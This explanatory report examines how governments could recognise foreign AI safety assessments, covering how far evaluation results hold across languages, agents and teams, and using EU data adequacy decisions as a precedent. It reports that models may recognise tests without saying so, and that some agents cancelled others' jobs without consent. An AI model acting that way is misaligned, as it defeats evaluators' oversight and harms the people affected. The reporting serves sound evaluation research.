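# Scope and Purpose Limits on the Recognition of Foreign AI Safety Assessments

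## What does it mean to recognise a foreign AI safety assessment?

A safety assessment is a documented judgement, backed by tests or review, that an AI model or system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Recognising a foreign assessment means giving it legal or practical effect at home, for example when a regulator allows a product onto the market, or a ministry buys it, based on work done in another country. Governments have had agreements to recognise each other's assessments of ordinary goods since the 1990s, mostly for telecoms equipment, electronics and the manufacture of medicines, but they have barely begun to do this for AI.

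A few companies train the most capable models, people nearly everywhere use them, and few experts can test them well. Recognising foreign assessments is attractive because repeating every test in every country would tie up most of those experts. But governments are also wary of relying on what others tell them. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes governments that do not want to depend on either the companies' own claims or classified assessments by the United States.

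Whether an AI system is safe always depends on the circumstances. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) quotes the US standards agency NIST's definition of a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". An authority that accepts a foreign assessment therefore has to decide which conditions its acceptance covers. The scope of recognition consists of the products, versions, uses, risks, users, places and period for which the assessment counts.

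### Four kinds of assessment

The most common kind of assessment is the developer's own report. Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) often publish a system card or model report describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this field, classes such work as first-party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company has inside access that outsiders usually lack, but also a conflict of interest.

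In a third-party audit, an independent organisation checks the developer's claims and practices. If the developer controls the consultant doing the checking, ISO/IEC count the work as first-party. Audits also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a foreign authority that hears only that a model "passed an audit" learns little.

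An assessment body issues a certificate after checking a product, or a company's way of working, against a written list of requirements. This is conformity assessment, and EU law calls the third parties it authorises to do this "notified bodies". A certificate covers only the listed requirements, so a certified product can still have a flaw that the list's drafters never thought of.

The last kind is a regulator's approval, a public decision that a product may go on sale or into service. China has something close to this for AI. According to an interview in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland may have to complete security assessments and filings before launch. An approval combines evidence with a view of how much risk a particular society will accept, and that view may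 not suit another country even if the evidence is just as good there.

Testing by a government institute can look like an approval without being one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026). Developers often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can find out what the underlying model can do. The results are valuable evidence on national security risks, but a regulator in Lisbon would learn much less from them about the product sold there with its safeguards in place.

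### What an authority can accept

"We recognise your assessment" can mean at least five things, and an authority gives up a different amount of control with each.

Recognition can mean accepting a foreign body's test results and nothing more. For example, a British institute might measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, and a regulator in Brussels might apply its own limit to that figure. The regulator would be promising only not to rerun the test. *Looking ahead* (2025), a set of proposals for cooperation between the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute, recommended that the two align their methods so that each could recognise the other's risk measurements.

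A country can recognise a foreign assessment by accepting the assessor's competence. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA), a treaty on conformity assessment in listed sectors, normally works this way. The name misleads people, because the importing country's own rules still apply. For example, a laboratory in Japan might test a radio against European rules, and Europe would then admit the radio without a second test. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, stress that the importing country neither gives up nor adapts any of its safety objectives. A similar arrangement could work for AI if a country vouches for its testers. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports a plan to do this, and another government could trust the certified firms to test against that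 government's rules.

Accepting a certificate goes further, since the authority adopts the certificate's conclusion, though that conclusion may be narrow. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), guidance from an international forum of medical device regulators, describes an authority whose law let it accept foreign certificates for a manufacturer's quality management, but not a foreign regulator's decision on the device's technical file. A certificate that an AI developer manages risk in an orderly way likewise does not establish that a given model is safe.

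Accepting a foreign approval is a bigger step. Australian law lists overseas regulators whose marketing authorisations can support an application to sell a medical device there. The device must still meet Australian requirements, and the Australian regulator audits some applications.

The broadest form of recognition treats foreign rules as equivalent to domestic ones, so that a product lawful abroad is also lawful at home. New Zealand and Australia do this for many goods, as do EU members among themselves. Correia de Brito and colleagues found no third example in 2016, and both arrangements rest on unusually deep economic integration and shared institutions. For AI, even comparing the rules is hard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that governments name similar safety mechanisms but tend not to state thresholds. Two countries can therefore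 both require "safety testing" without knowing whether they would fail the same model.

### Mutual, one-sided, or merely persuasive

Recognition is mutual when two or more jurisdictions grant it to each other, but much of it is one-sided. The European Commission's adequacy decisions, which find that a foreign country protects personal data well enough to receive it, do not require that country to reciprocate. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) advises regulators that they can often proceed without the other authority's active participation, using public information and documents from the manufacturer. One-sided recognition is probably the realistic route for a small country with no AI testing institute, because it has little to offer in exchange.

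Reliance is weaker than recognition because the authority uses the foreign assessment as evidence but still makes its own decision. Singapore's health regulator, for example, runs a shortened review for devices that an authority on its list has already approved, provided there are no essential differences in intended use. It can ask for more information, and it makes the final decision. Medical regulators treat recognition as a type of reliance with little or no further review, so the two terms are not always clearly distinct. Reliance and recognition may save almost the same amount of work, but a relying authority is responsible for its own decision, even if the foreign assessment turns out to be wrong.

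### Six questions of scope

Whichever of these an authority chooses, it then has to draw the boundaries.

| Dimension | What the recognising authority must answer |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Is the model or system on offer here the one that the assessors examined? |
| Use | For which tasks did they judge it acceptable, and is the local task among them? |
| Risk | Which harms did they look for, and which did they leave out? |
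| Users | Whom did they expect to operate it, and who will do so here? |
| Place and language | Did they test it in the languages and settings in which people here will use it? |
| Time | Until what date, or what event, does the result count? |

Medical device regulators have the most practice with the first question. Brazil's regulator requires a device to be "essentially identical" to the one approved abroad, with the same composition, intended use, manufacturer and manufacturing process. The same principle can apply to AI, but it is harder to check. An inspector can compare the physical composition of devices, whereas the developer of an online AI service can change the model or the filters around it overnight without changing the service's name.

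An assessment's version and time limits are therefore hard to separate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when they no longer hold. An expiry date alone would miss most of the ways a finding can become invalid.

An authority that accepts a foreign assessment broadly may overlook risks the assessment left out. One useful test measures how much a model adds to what a malicious user could already do without it. Across the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, that test appears only in the EU's Code of Practice and a 2024 British document. An authority worried about biological weapons could therefore accept an honest foreign assessment that did not include the test.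 IMDRF describe a sensible response to a similar problem. A regulator found that its foreign counterpart exempted low-risk devices from registration, which left no assessment of them to accept, so it relied on the counterpart only for moderate- and high-risk devices.

The users and languages an assessment covers get less attention than they deserve. A system judged safe for doctors to use may not be safe for patients. Safeguards may also work differently depending on where and how people use a system. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records this as a point of agreement among the government institutes that produced it. It recommends that evaluators consider performance across languages and cultures, which may mean running the tests in several languages.

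### The model, the system and the use

General-purpose models make the second row of the table by far the hardest. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) distinguishes the model, the core engine, from the system, the complete product around it, including its documents, filters and tools. The use is what particular people do with that system in a particular setting.

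The institute shows why the distinction matters with the example of a general-purpose model that may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same model may invent a refund policy, and if the chatbot controls payments, it may pay the wrong refund. The weakness is the same in all three cases, but money is lost only in the last, and testing the model alone would not have revealed that loss. Strong scores on public benchmarks do not establish that a system is fit for deployment, because it can still fail once a company connects the model to its own data and procedures.

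Medical devices are a poor guide here because their approvals apply to an intended use that the manufacturer states. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, since customers think of most of them later. A foreign assessment of such a model therefore often includes no stated use that a recognising authority could compare with the uses in its own assessments.

ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. In a hypothetical example, a foreign institute verifies that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, and that result is true in every country. Deciding whether that refusal rate is good enough for a crisis helpline in Nairobi is validation, and someone who knows the helpline has to do it.

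Model assessments are still useful. Dangerous knowledge or hacking skill in a model can reach every product built on it, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model itself. They want sector-specific and deployment-level checks as well.

Authorities cannot easily rely on assessments of whole systems instead, even though these do name a use, partly because there are too few. Most testing work still concerns models, which is why the pilot reported in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. System results also depend so much on their setting that Singapore AISI lists comparison between deployments as an open problem. An authority must therefore choose between model results, which are easier to compare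 but answer few local questions, and system results, which answer more of them but mostly for someone else's system.

### How things stand in late 2026

There is no general regime for recognising AI safety assessments. Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows for the use of assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the Union, but as of December 2026 the EU has concluded no agreement specific to AI certificates. A few frontier AI laws contain deeming clauses, which treat compliance with another regime as compliance with the law itself. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still presents mutual recognition of governance rules as a proposal.

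Governments do cooperate on evaluation methods. An international network of institutes, whose ten members include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists comparability between evaluations as one aim, but no member has to accept another's findings. In October Britain and Canada agreed to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, in a statement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Great Britain*. This is a plan to create the conditions for recognition. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* explains that these conditions are missing because evaluation methods advance faster than the formal standards that would make results reusable in another jurisdiction.

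*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, scores countries on "mutual recognition of certification". One of its criteria is whether the national accreditation body has signed a worldwide accreditation arrangement. Such arrangements concern the general competence of assessors, so a country can meet this criterion for "mutual recognition" without having accepted any foreign assessment of an AI model.

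## How far does a safety result hold outside the conditions in which it was obtained?

An authority that relies on a foreign assessment applies a result obtained under one set of conditions to another. The risk depends on how much the result would change if somebody repeated the test under local conditions. Researchers have measured how results change with new languages, new test settings and new arrangements of AI agents. Some of these new conditions made no detectable difference, but in one experiment a safety score fell by 59 percentage points even though the underlying model stayed the same.

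### What an evaluation fixes

An evaluation consists of a set of tasks for a model and a rule for scoring its answers. The people who run it make many choices. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that the international network of AI institutes completed in July, lists the choices that evaluators should write down.

Several companies may host the same model, and some compress it or limit how much text it can take in at once, so customers of different hosts can get materially different capabilities. Evaluators should therefore record the host as well as the version. They should also record the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, and whether its safeguards are on, because tests for dangerous capabilities often run with safeguards off.

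The result also depends on the test questions, which are in a particular language and cover particular subjects. A model trained on those questions will score higher than it should. Another AI model, the "judge", often marks the answers because human markers are slow and expensive.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who reports the average success rate would publish 20%, while one who reports the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would publish 89%.

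Evaluators also differ in how hard they work to draw out what a model can do, which the field calls capability elicitation. They reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, or give it better tools. Without this work, a test can badly underestimate a model's abilities. A test can also overestimate them if evaluators keep adjusting their instructions to suit its particular questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends tuning on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of them, and reporting results only on questions not used for tuning.

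Testing almost always differs from real use in that the model is being evaluated, and models may behave differently when something in the input suggests this. Evaluators can check a model's answers for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES caution that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Safety cases

Concluding from test scores that a system is safe requires an argument. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and offer low scores on a set of hacking tasks as evidence. The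 argument would explain why those scores make a real attack unlikely.

A safety argument can fail when the application or the environment changes, even if the model stays the same. For example, the developer of an assistant that drafts letters for hospital clerks might argue that mistakes will do little harm because a clerk reads every letter before sending it. If the hospital also lets the assistant change appointments directly, the argument doesn't cover those changes. The argument also fails if another hospital uses the assistant only to draft letters but its clerks are too busy to read them.

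Some safety arguments rest on a comparison, for instance that a system is no worse than what people used before. Lee and colleagues regard such reasoning as common in AI because evaluators often lack an agreed right answer to measure against. These arguments complicate the recognition of foreign assessments because the alternative to the system can differ between countries. A symptom checker may be safer than the overloaded telephone line it replaces in one country but more dangerous than the nurse it would replace in another.

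In traditional engineering, a safety case mostly holds until the next design change, since the same inputs produce the same outputs. Safety results for AI systems are less settled. Developers discover some capabilities only after training or after release, and a company that builds an application on somebody else's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Lee and colleagues also say that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can change a system's risks. This is a good reason to retest a fine-tuned model, but an authority still would not know how much a particular round of fine-tuning had reduced its safety.

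A safety case is still more useful to a foreign authority than a bare score, because a good safety case states its assumptions and the authority can check whether any are false in its own jurisdiction.

### What happened when institutes tested in several languages

Joint tests by the international network show some of these effects directly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) identifies three published exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a round on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a round on AI agents in July 2025, without the United States. It found no later ones.

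*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the work and ran the models. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). Native speakers at the participating institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable. The paper does not identify which model produced which results.

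On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. These averages obscure larger differences. On jailbreaking, at least one model's score fell to roughly 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points. On privacy, one model scored about 14% lower in English than in its best other language.

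Canada's institute tested the models in Cantonese on a smaller set of prompts and found that they gave unacceptable answers about as often as in English, but not always to the same prompts. A foreign authority that compared only the two rates would wrongly conclude that the English test had already found the Cantonese problems.

Part of the variation came from the method. An AI judge marked all the answers first, and in six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human markers in more than 5% of cases, reaching 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Usually the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had marked the answer as safe because of the warning. An automated score for Japanese is therefore much weaker evidence than the same score for a language in which the judge and humans nearly always agree.

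National law also affected the marking. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian markers applied Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired in 2016, so complying with the prompt was harmless in Canada but would be a safety failure in some other countries.

The exercise does not show how closely two countries' results would agree if each ran the whole test alone. Singapore tested all ten languages, only Japan and Australia ran independent tests, in one language each, and the published figures come from a single run. Vij and colleagues report that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in the answers rather than the markers' subjectivity. But many languages had few markers to check one another, so small gaps between languages deserve little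 weight.

### What changed when the models became agents

AI agents take actions, such as searching files, sending messages or moving money, as well as answering questions. In the July 2025 round, institutes gave agents tasks involving fraud and the leakage of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of two models passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The best category of agent results was below the worst category from the earlier chat tests.

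A model is probably less safe as an agent, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The two rounds used different models and different tasks, and the pass rate reflected competence as well as safety. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in a failure of execution. An authority would therefore be badly wrong to read a 46% pass rate as meaning that the agent was unsafe 54% of the time.

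Translation caused some of the failures. The institutes translated about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks, and sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, so the agent failed for a reason unrelated to its behaviour. Each model was tested on only 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

The AI judges did worse here than in the chat tests. One disagreed with the human markers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so no single correction would fix an automated score.

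In a cybersecurity test, a group of institutes led by Britain's kept the tasks the same and changed the settings around two openly available models one at a time. The tasks were hacking puzzles from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. The choice of collection had the biggest influence on success. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, possibly because the tools overlapped. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. In a separate Korean test on fraud and leakage, temperature made no significant difference.

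The institutes also looked at how long the agents could keep working. Although one model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, doubling the allowance barely helped, because the model mostly used it on approaches that led nowhere. This result should not be applied to stronger models, which may make better use of a larger allowance. NAAIMES advise that more reasoning effort generally improves performance.

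Repeating the attempts revealed much more variation. On Intercode, one model had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did on 39. For about half the tasks, an evaluator who ran a single attempt could have concluded either that the model had the skill or that it lacked it, depending on luck.

### From one agent to several

Companies increasingly use several AI agents together, but most safety tests still examine one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single agent's safer choices carry over to teams. They asked five of Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge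 $500. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people, which already brings the average to $1,445. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide what to give up.

In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The researchers ran most combinations about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

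Mythos Preview's result reversed on a second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Its team scored only 3 points below the single agent, while the gaps for the other four models were 12 to 17 points. An assessor who assumed that the gap on the news task would be similar in a hospital would have missed the largest failure in the study.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Across all models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team, and controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap to about 4 points. The explanation worked less well on the news task. Making one agent responsible for safety and having the manager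 write a safety specification brought teams close to the single agent's score in most cases. Group chat among the agents did not reliably help.

These figures show that the organisation of a team can matter as much as the choice of model, so an assessment that names the model but not how the team was organised omits information an authority would need. They are not an estimate of how often agent teams would harm real patients, because the task forced a choice between safety and cost, and all the models came from one company.

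In that study all the agents worked for the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person while sharing a scarce resource. In one of its four settings, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move another patient's routine appointment and rebook it. The researchers compared a single agent that dealt with every caller to a team in which each caller had their own agent.

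When patients gave all their information in one call, the team running on GPT-5.6-sol handled 92.8% of cases successfully, and the single agent handled 96.8%. When the same kind of information arrived in pieces over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9% and the single agent's to 92.6%. The model and the job were the same, but the change in how patients called widened the gap from 4 points to about 36.

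Some behaviour appeared only because other agents were present. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, those running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank one another's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times in each run. Claude Opus 5 never did so. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed this difference. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured how well the group performed rather than safety itself, although an urgent patient missing a deadline is close to a safety failure.

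A team can also outperform a single agent. With better instructions, the clinic team running on Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. A single-agent result is therefore not even a reliable upper limit for a team.

### What common methods can and cannot do

If institutes recorded their conditions in the same way, an authority could at least tell why two results differ. The main contribution of the NAAIMES guidance is to recommend such common records, including full logs, the model version, the host, the settings, the instructions and the exact version of the test code. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score the models they compare in the same way. The way they get answers out of a model may have to vary, because instructions that suit one model can make another look weaker than it is.

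In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US agency NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The voluntary guide covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has also used results from 22 leading models on three sets of questions to demonstrate statistical methods that often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely. These methods help an authority judge whether two scores really differ, but they do not cover the uncertainty from moving a system to a hospital or language outside the test.

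The network's guidance deals mainly with automated tests of what a model can do. It omits most of what a recognising authority would want to know, including tests of safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of how much a model helps its users, and the interpretation of results. Two institutes could follow the guidance, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the product is safe. UK AISI expects the members to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance, which would fill one of the larger gaps.

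Secrecy can also make it hard to judge how far a result holds. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), calls for enough detail that others can understand, trust and responsibly use a result. But the Canadian approach allows evaluators to withhold material that would help people who want to cause harm, such as test questions about biological weapons or a successful way around a safeguard. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that some testing in the United States can take place in classified settings. Unless an agreement between institutes gives it access, a foreign authority may therefore know least about the conditions behind the results that concern it most.

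### Why evidence of danger is easier to reuse than evidence of safety

Evidence that a model has a capability holds up best in new conditions. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in a British laboratory, a regulator in Brazil does not need to repeat the test to believe that it can. The model might fail elsewhere with worse instructions or fewer tools, but a determined user could recreate the laboratory's set-up. Models sometimes find the answers online or exploit a flaw in the test, so the regulator needs to see that the evaluators checked for this. The regulator also needs to know that the evaluators tested the version on sale, since a compressed version may have lost the skill.

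A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. The model may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. A finding that a model cannot do something is therefore much stronger if the evaluators tried many set-ups and saw no progress in any of them than if they ran the test once. Even then, the finding may no longer hold after somebody fine-tunes the model or connects it to a new tool.

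Evidence that a harm will not occur is the least reusable, because it holds only if the model behaves well, the safeguards work in the user's language, the surrounding system does not turn a small error into a large one, and people use the product roughly as the assessors expected. In both the Japanese jailbreaking results and the case of the sepsis teams, one of these conditions failed while the others stayed much the same.

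Findings about the developer itself depend less on where its models are used. For example, whether a company protects its models from theft does not depend on the language its customers speak. Brundage and colleagues treat governance and safety culture as changing slowly enough for periodic deep assessments, but want continuous monitoring of product behaviour. An authority in Nairobi could reasonably rely on a recent foreign review of a company's governance, but the review would not show how the company's model behaves in Kiswahili.

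## How do adequacy decisions tie approval to covered purposes?

The European Union has relied on other countries' oversight for decades, though for personal data rather than AI. Since 1995, EU law has generally prohibited companies from sending personal data outside the Union unless it is protected there. The easiest way to meet this condition is an adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that the destination protects data well enough. Every adequacy decision has limits, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has struck down two of them.

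### How the Commission makes a decision

Article 45 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires the Commission to examine a foreign country's laws and courts, including the powers of police and intelligence agencies to obtain data. The Commission must also check that an independent regulator enforces the rules and consider the country's international commitments.

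If the Commission is satisfied, it proposes a decision. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national data protection regulators, then gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it. The European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission at any time to change or withdraw a decision they think exceeds its powers. For Brazil, the formal procedure took less than five months. The Commission launched it in September 2025 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*) and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026.

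The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which covers Brazil, explains this standard by reference to the Court's case law. The country's rules may differ from the GDPR if they protect data effectively in practice. The European Commission judges the system as a whole, including limits on the government as well as rules for companies, so a country with an excellent privacy law for business can still fail if its intelligence agencies face too few restrictions.

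Once the decision is in force, a company in Lyon can send customer records to a supplier in São Paulo as freely as to one in Munich, without further authorisation. National regulators have to respect the decision even if they disagree with it. A regulator with doubts can go to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice.

Even with the decision, the company in Lyon must comply with the rest of the GDPR. It still needs a lawful reason to share the records, and it may share only what the purpose requires. An article in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 2001* (2002), on Canada, already limited that decision to the adequacy of Canadian protection and left the other conditions on processing in place.

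The Commission judges Brazil's legal system, not the supplier in São Paulo. Most of the 49 pages on Brazil deal with statutes, court rulings, the regulator's powers and oversight of the intelligence services, and nobody examined the supplier's databases. The decision therefore assures the company in Lyon only that Brazilian law requires the supplier to store data securely and that somebody can penalise it if it does not. The closest equivalent for AI would be to approve a country's whole system for assessing and supervising AI, which is much broader than accepting the assessment of one model.

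### What six decisions cover

Article 45 requires the Commission to specify the territory and sectors to which a decision applies. The Commission can approve a whole country, a territory, particular sectors or an international organisation, such as the European Patent Organisation, which it approved in July 2025. The table compares six decisions.

| Country | What the decision covers | What it leaves out | Why |
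|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (2001) | Organisations subject to the federal private-sector privacy act | Public bodies and non-commercial activity | The act does not apply to them |
| Japan (2019) | Businesses subject to the national privacy act and a set of supplementary rules | Press work, professional writing, academic study, religious and political activity | The act exempts them from its main rules |
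| South Korea (2021) | Organisations subject to the national privacy act and a set of supplementary rules | Missionary work, choosing party candidates, some credit data | The act's main safeguards do not apply to the first two, and another regulator supervises the credit data |
| United Kingdom (2021, renewed 2025) | Recipients under the UK's version of the GDPR, with a separate decision for law enforcement | In 2021, data sent for immigration control | A court had ruled against the UK's exemption for that purpose |
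| United States (2023) | Companies on a public list of certified participants | Every other organisation, and journalistic material | Protection depends on principles that each company undertakes to follow |
| Brazil (2026) | Organisations subject to the general data protection law | No list, but the law itself has exemptions | The decision's scope follows the law's |

The Canadian decision covers recipients subject to the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which the European Commission (2002) noted was taking effect in stages. In January 2002 the act extended to personal health information at the organisations already covered, and in January 2004 to every organisation collecting data in the course of commercial activity. The EU's recognition expanded with the act, without the Commission having to amend its decision. This saves work, but it also lets a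 foreign parliament change what the EU has recognised. The Commission kept the power to amend the decision if Canadian law changed, but this helps only if it notices the change and acts.

Brazil's decision uses the same technique. Article 1 covers transfers to organisations subject to Brazil's general data protection law and lists no exclusions. That law applies only in part to public safety, defence, state security and criminal investigation, although Brazil's Supreme Court has held that its main principles bind even the intelligence services. MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* reports that the Commission acknowledged Brazil had no specific law on data processing in those areas.

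Brazil recognised the EU's data protection at the same time, but with different wording. According to Kennedys' *EU*, the Brazilian regulator's resolution expressly excludes transfers made only for public safety, defence, state security or criminal investigation. Kanstinger adds that police forces therefore cannot use the two decisions to exchange operational data, and that a separate agreement with Europol, the EU's police agency, governs those exchanges. A company therefore has to read both texts to find out what the mutual recognition covers.

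The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019), which covers Japan, defines its exclusions by type of recipient and purpose. It excludes universities to the extent that they process the data for academic study, and newspapers to the extent that they process it for press purposes. A newspaper can receive its European subscribers' billing details under the decision. If it also wanted them for a story, the exclusion would apply, because an excluded purpose need only be part of the reason for processing the data.

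These exclusions follow gaps in Japanese law. According to the decision's recitals, which Proteus Cyber reproduces, Japan's privacy act exempted such processing from its central rules and from the regulator's enforcement powers. The Commission had no protection to recognise for that processing. Brazil's law exempts academic research only in part. Researchers still need a legal basis for using the data, and the law's general principles still apply. The Commission therefore left academic research out of the Japanese decision but not the Brazilian one.

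Some gaps were small enough for Japan to fill. A 2023 European Commission staff document describes the supplementary rules Japan adopted for data transferred from the EU. Among other things, they treat more kinds of information as sensitive. A company in Osaka may therefore have to handle a French customer's data more carefully than a Japanese customer's.

South Korea also adopted supplementary rules. The exclusions in its adequacy decision show how easily a summary can change the scope of recognition. CNPD's *International transfers of personal data* (2021), guidance from Luxembourg's data protection regulator, describes the decision as not applying to transfers to religious organisations or political parties. Reed Smith's *South Korea granted adequacy decision* quotes narrower wording, which excludes only missionary activities by religious organisations and the nomination of candidates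 by political parties. Under that wording, the decision covers a church's payroll data. Both sources also describe an exclusion for credit data, which the CNPD guidance describes as limited to organisations under Korea's Financial Services Commission.

The United Kingdom is the only country with an EU adequacy decision for law enforcement. The EU has a separate data protection law for police and prosecutors. The Commission assessed the United Kingdom under that law and the GDPR at the same time, but adopted a separate decision under each. Approval for commercial use therefore did not cover police use.

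The United States has the most selective arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) covers only organisations that have certified to the US Department of Commerce that they follow the principles of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. They must renew the certification every year and be subject to enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, or by the Department of Transportation. The FTC's powers have exceptions, including for banks and the business of insurance, so a European company generally cannot use the decision to send data to an American bank.

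The Data Privacy Framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Certified companies accept limits on using the data for new purposes. Companies certify themselves, so the certification is closer to a developer's promise than to a third-party audit, but a US agency can punish a company that breaks its promise.

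### How approval lapses or ends

The GDPR requires the Commission to review each adequacy decision at least every four years, but the Commission has often set a shorter first interval. It set one year for the United States because that decision relied on new safeguards that the Commission wanted to see working. It set two years for Japan and the full four for Brazil.

The Commission has not always kept to these intervals. It published its report on Japan in April 2023, more than four years after the decision. South Korea was on a three-year review cycle, but the review meeting took place after nearly four years and the report came out after more than four and a half. Both decisions remained in force in the meantime because neither has an end date.

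The UK decisions do have an end date, since Britain had left the EU and could change its data protection law. The Commission adopted them in June 2021 for four years, gave them what it called a technical extension in June 2025, and renewed them that December. With an end date, the Commission must act to keep the recognition in force, whereas with an ordinary review it must act to end it. The extension shows that an authority can still postpone deciding whether protection remains adequate, but an end date forces it to do so publicly.

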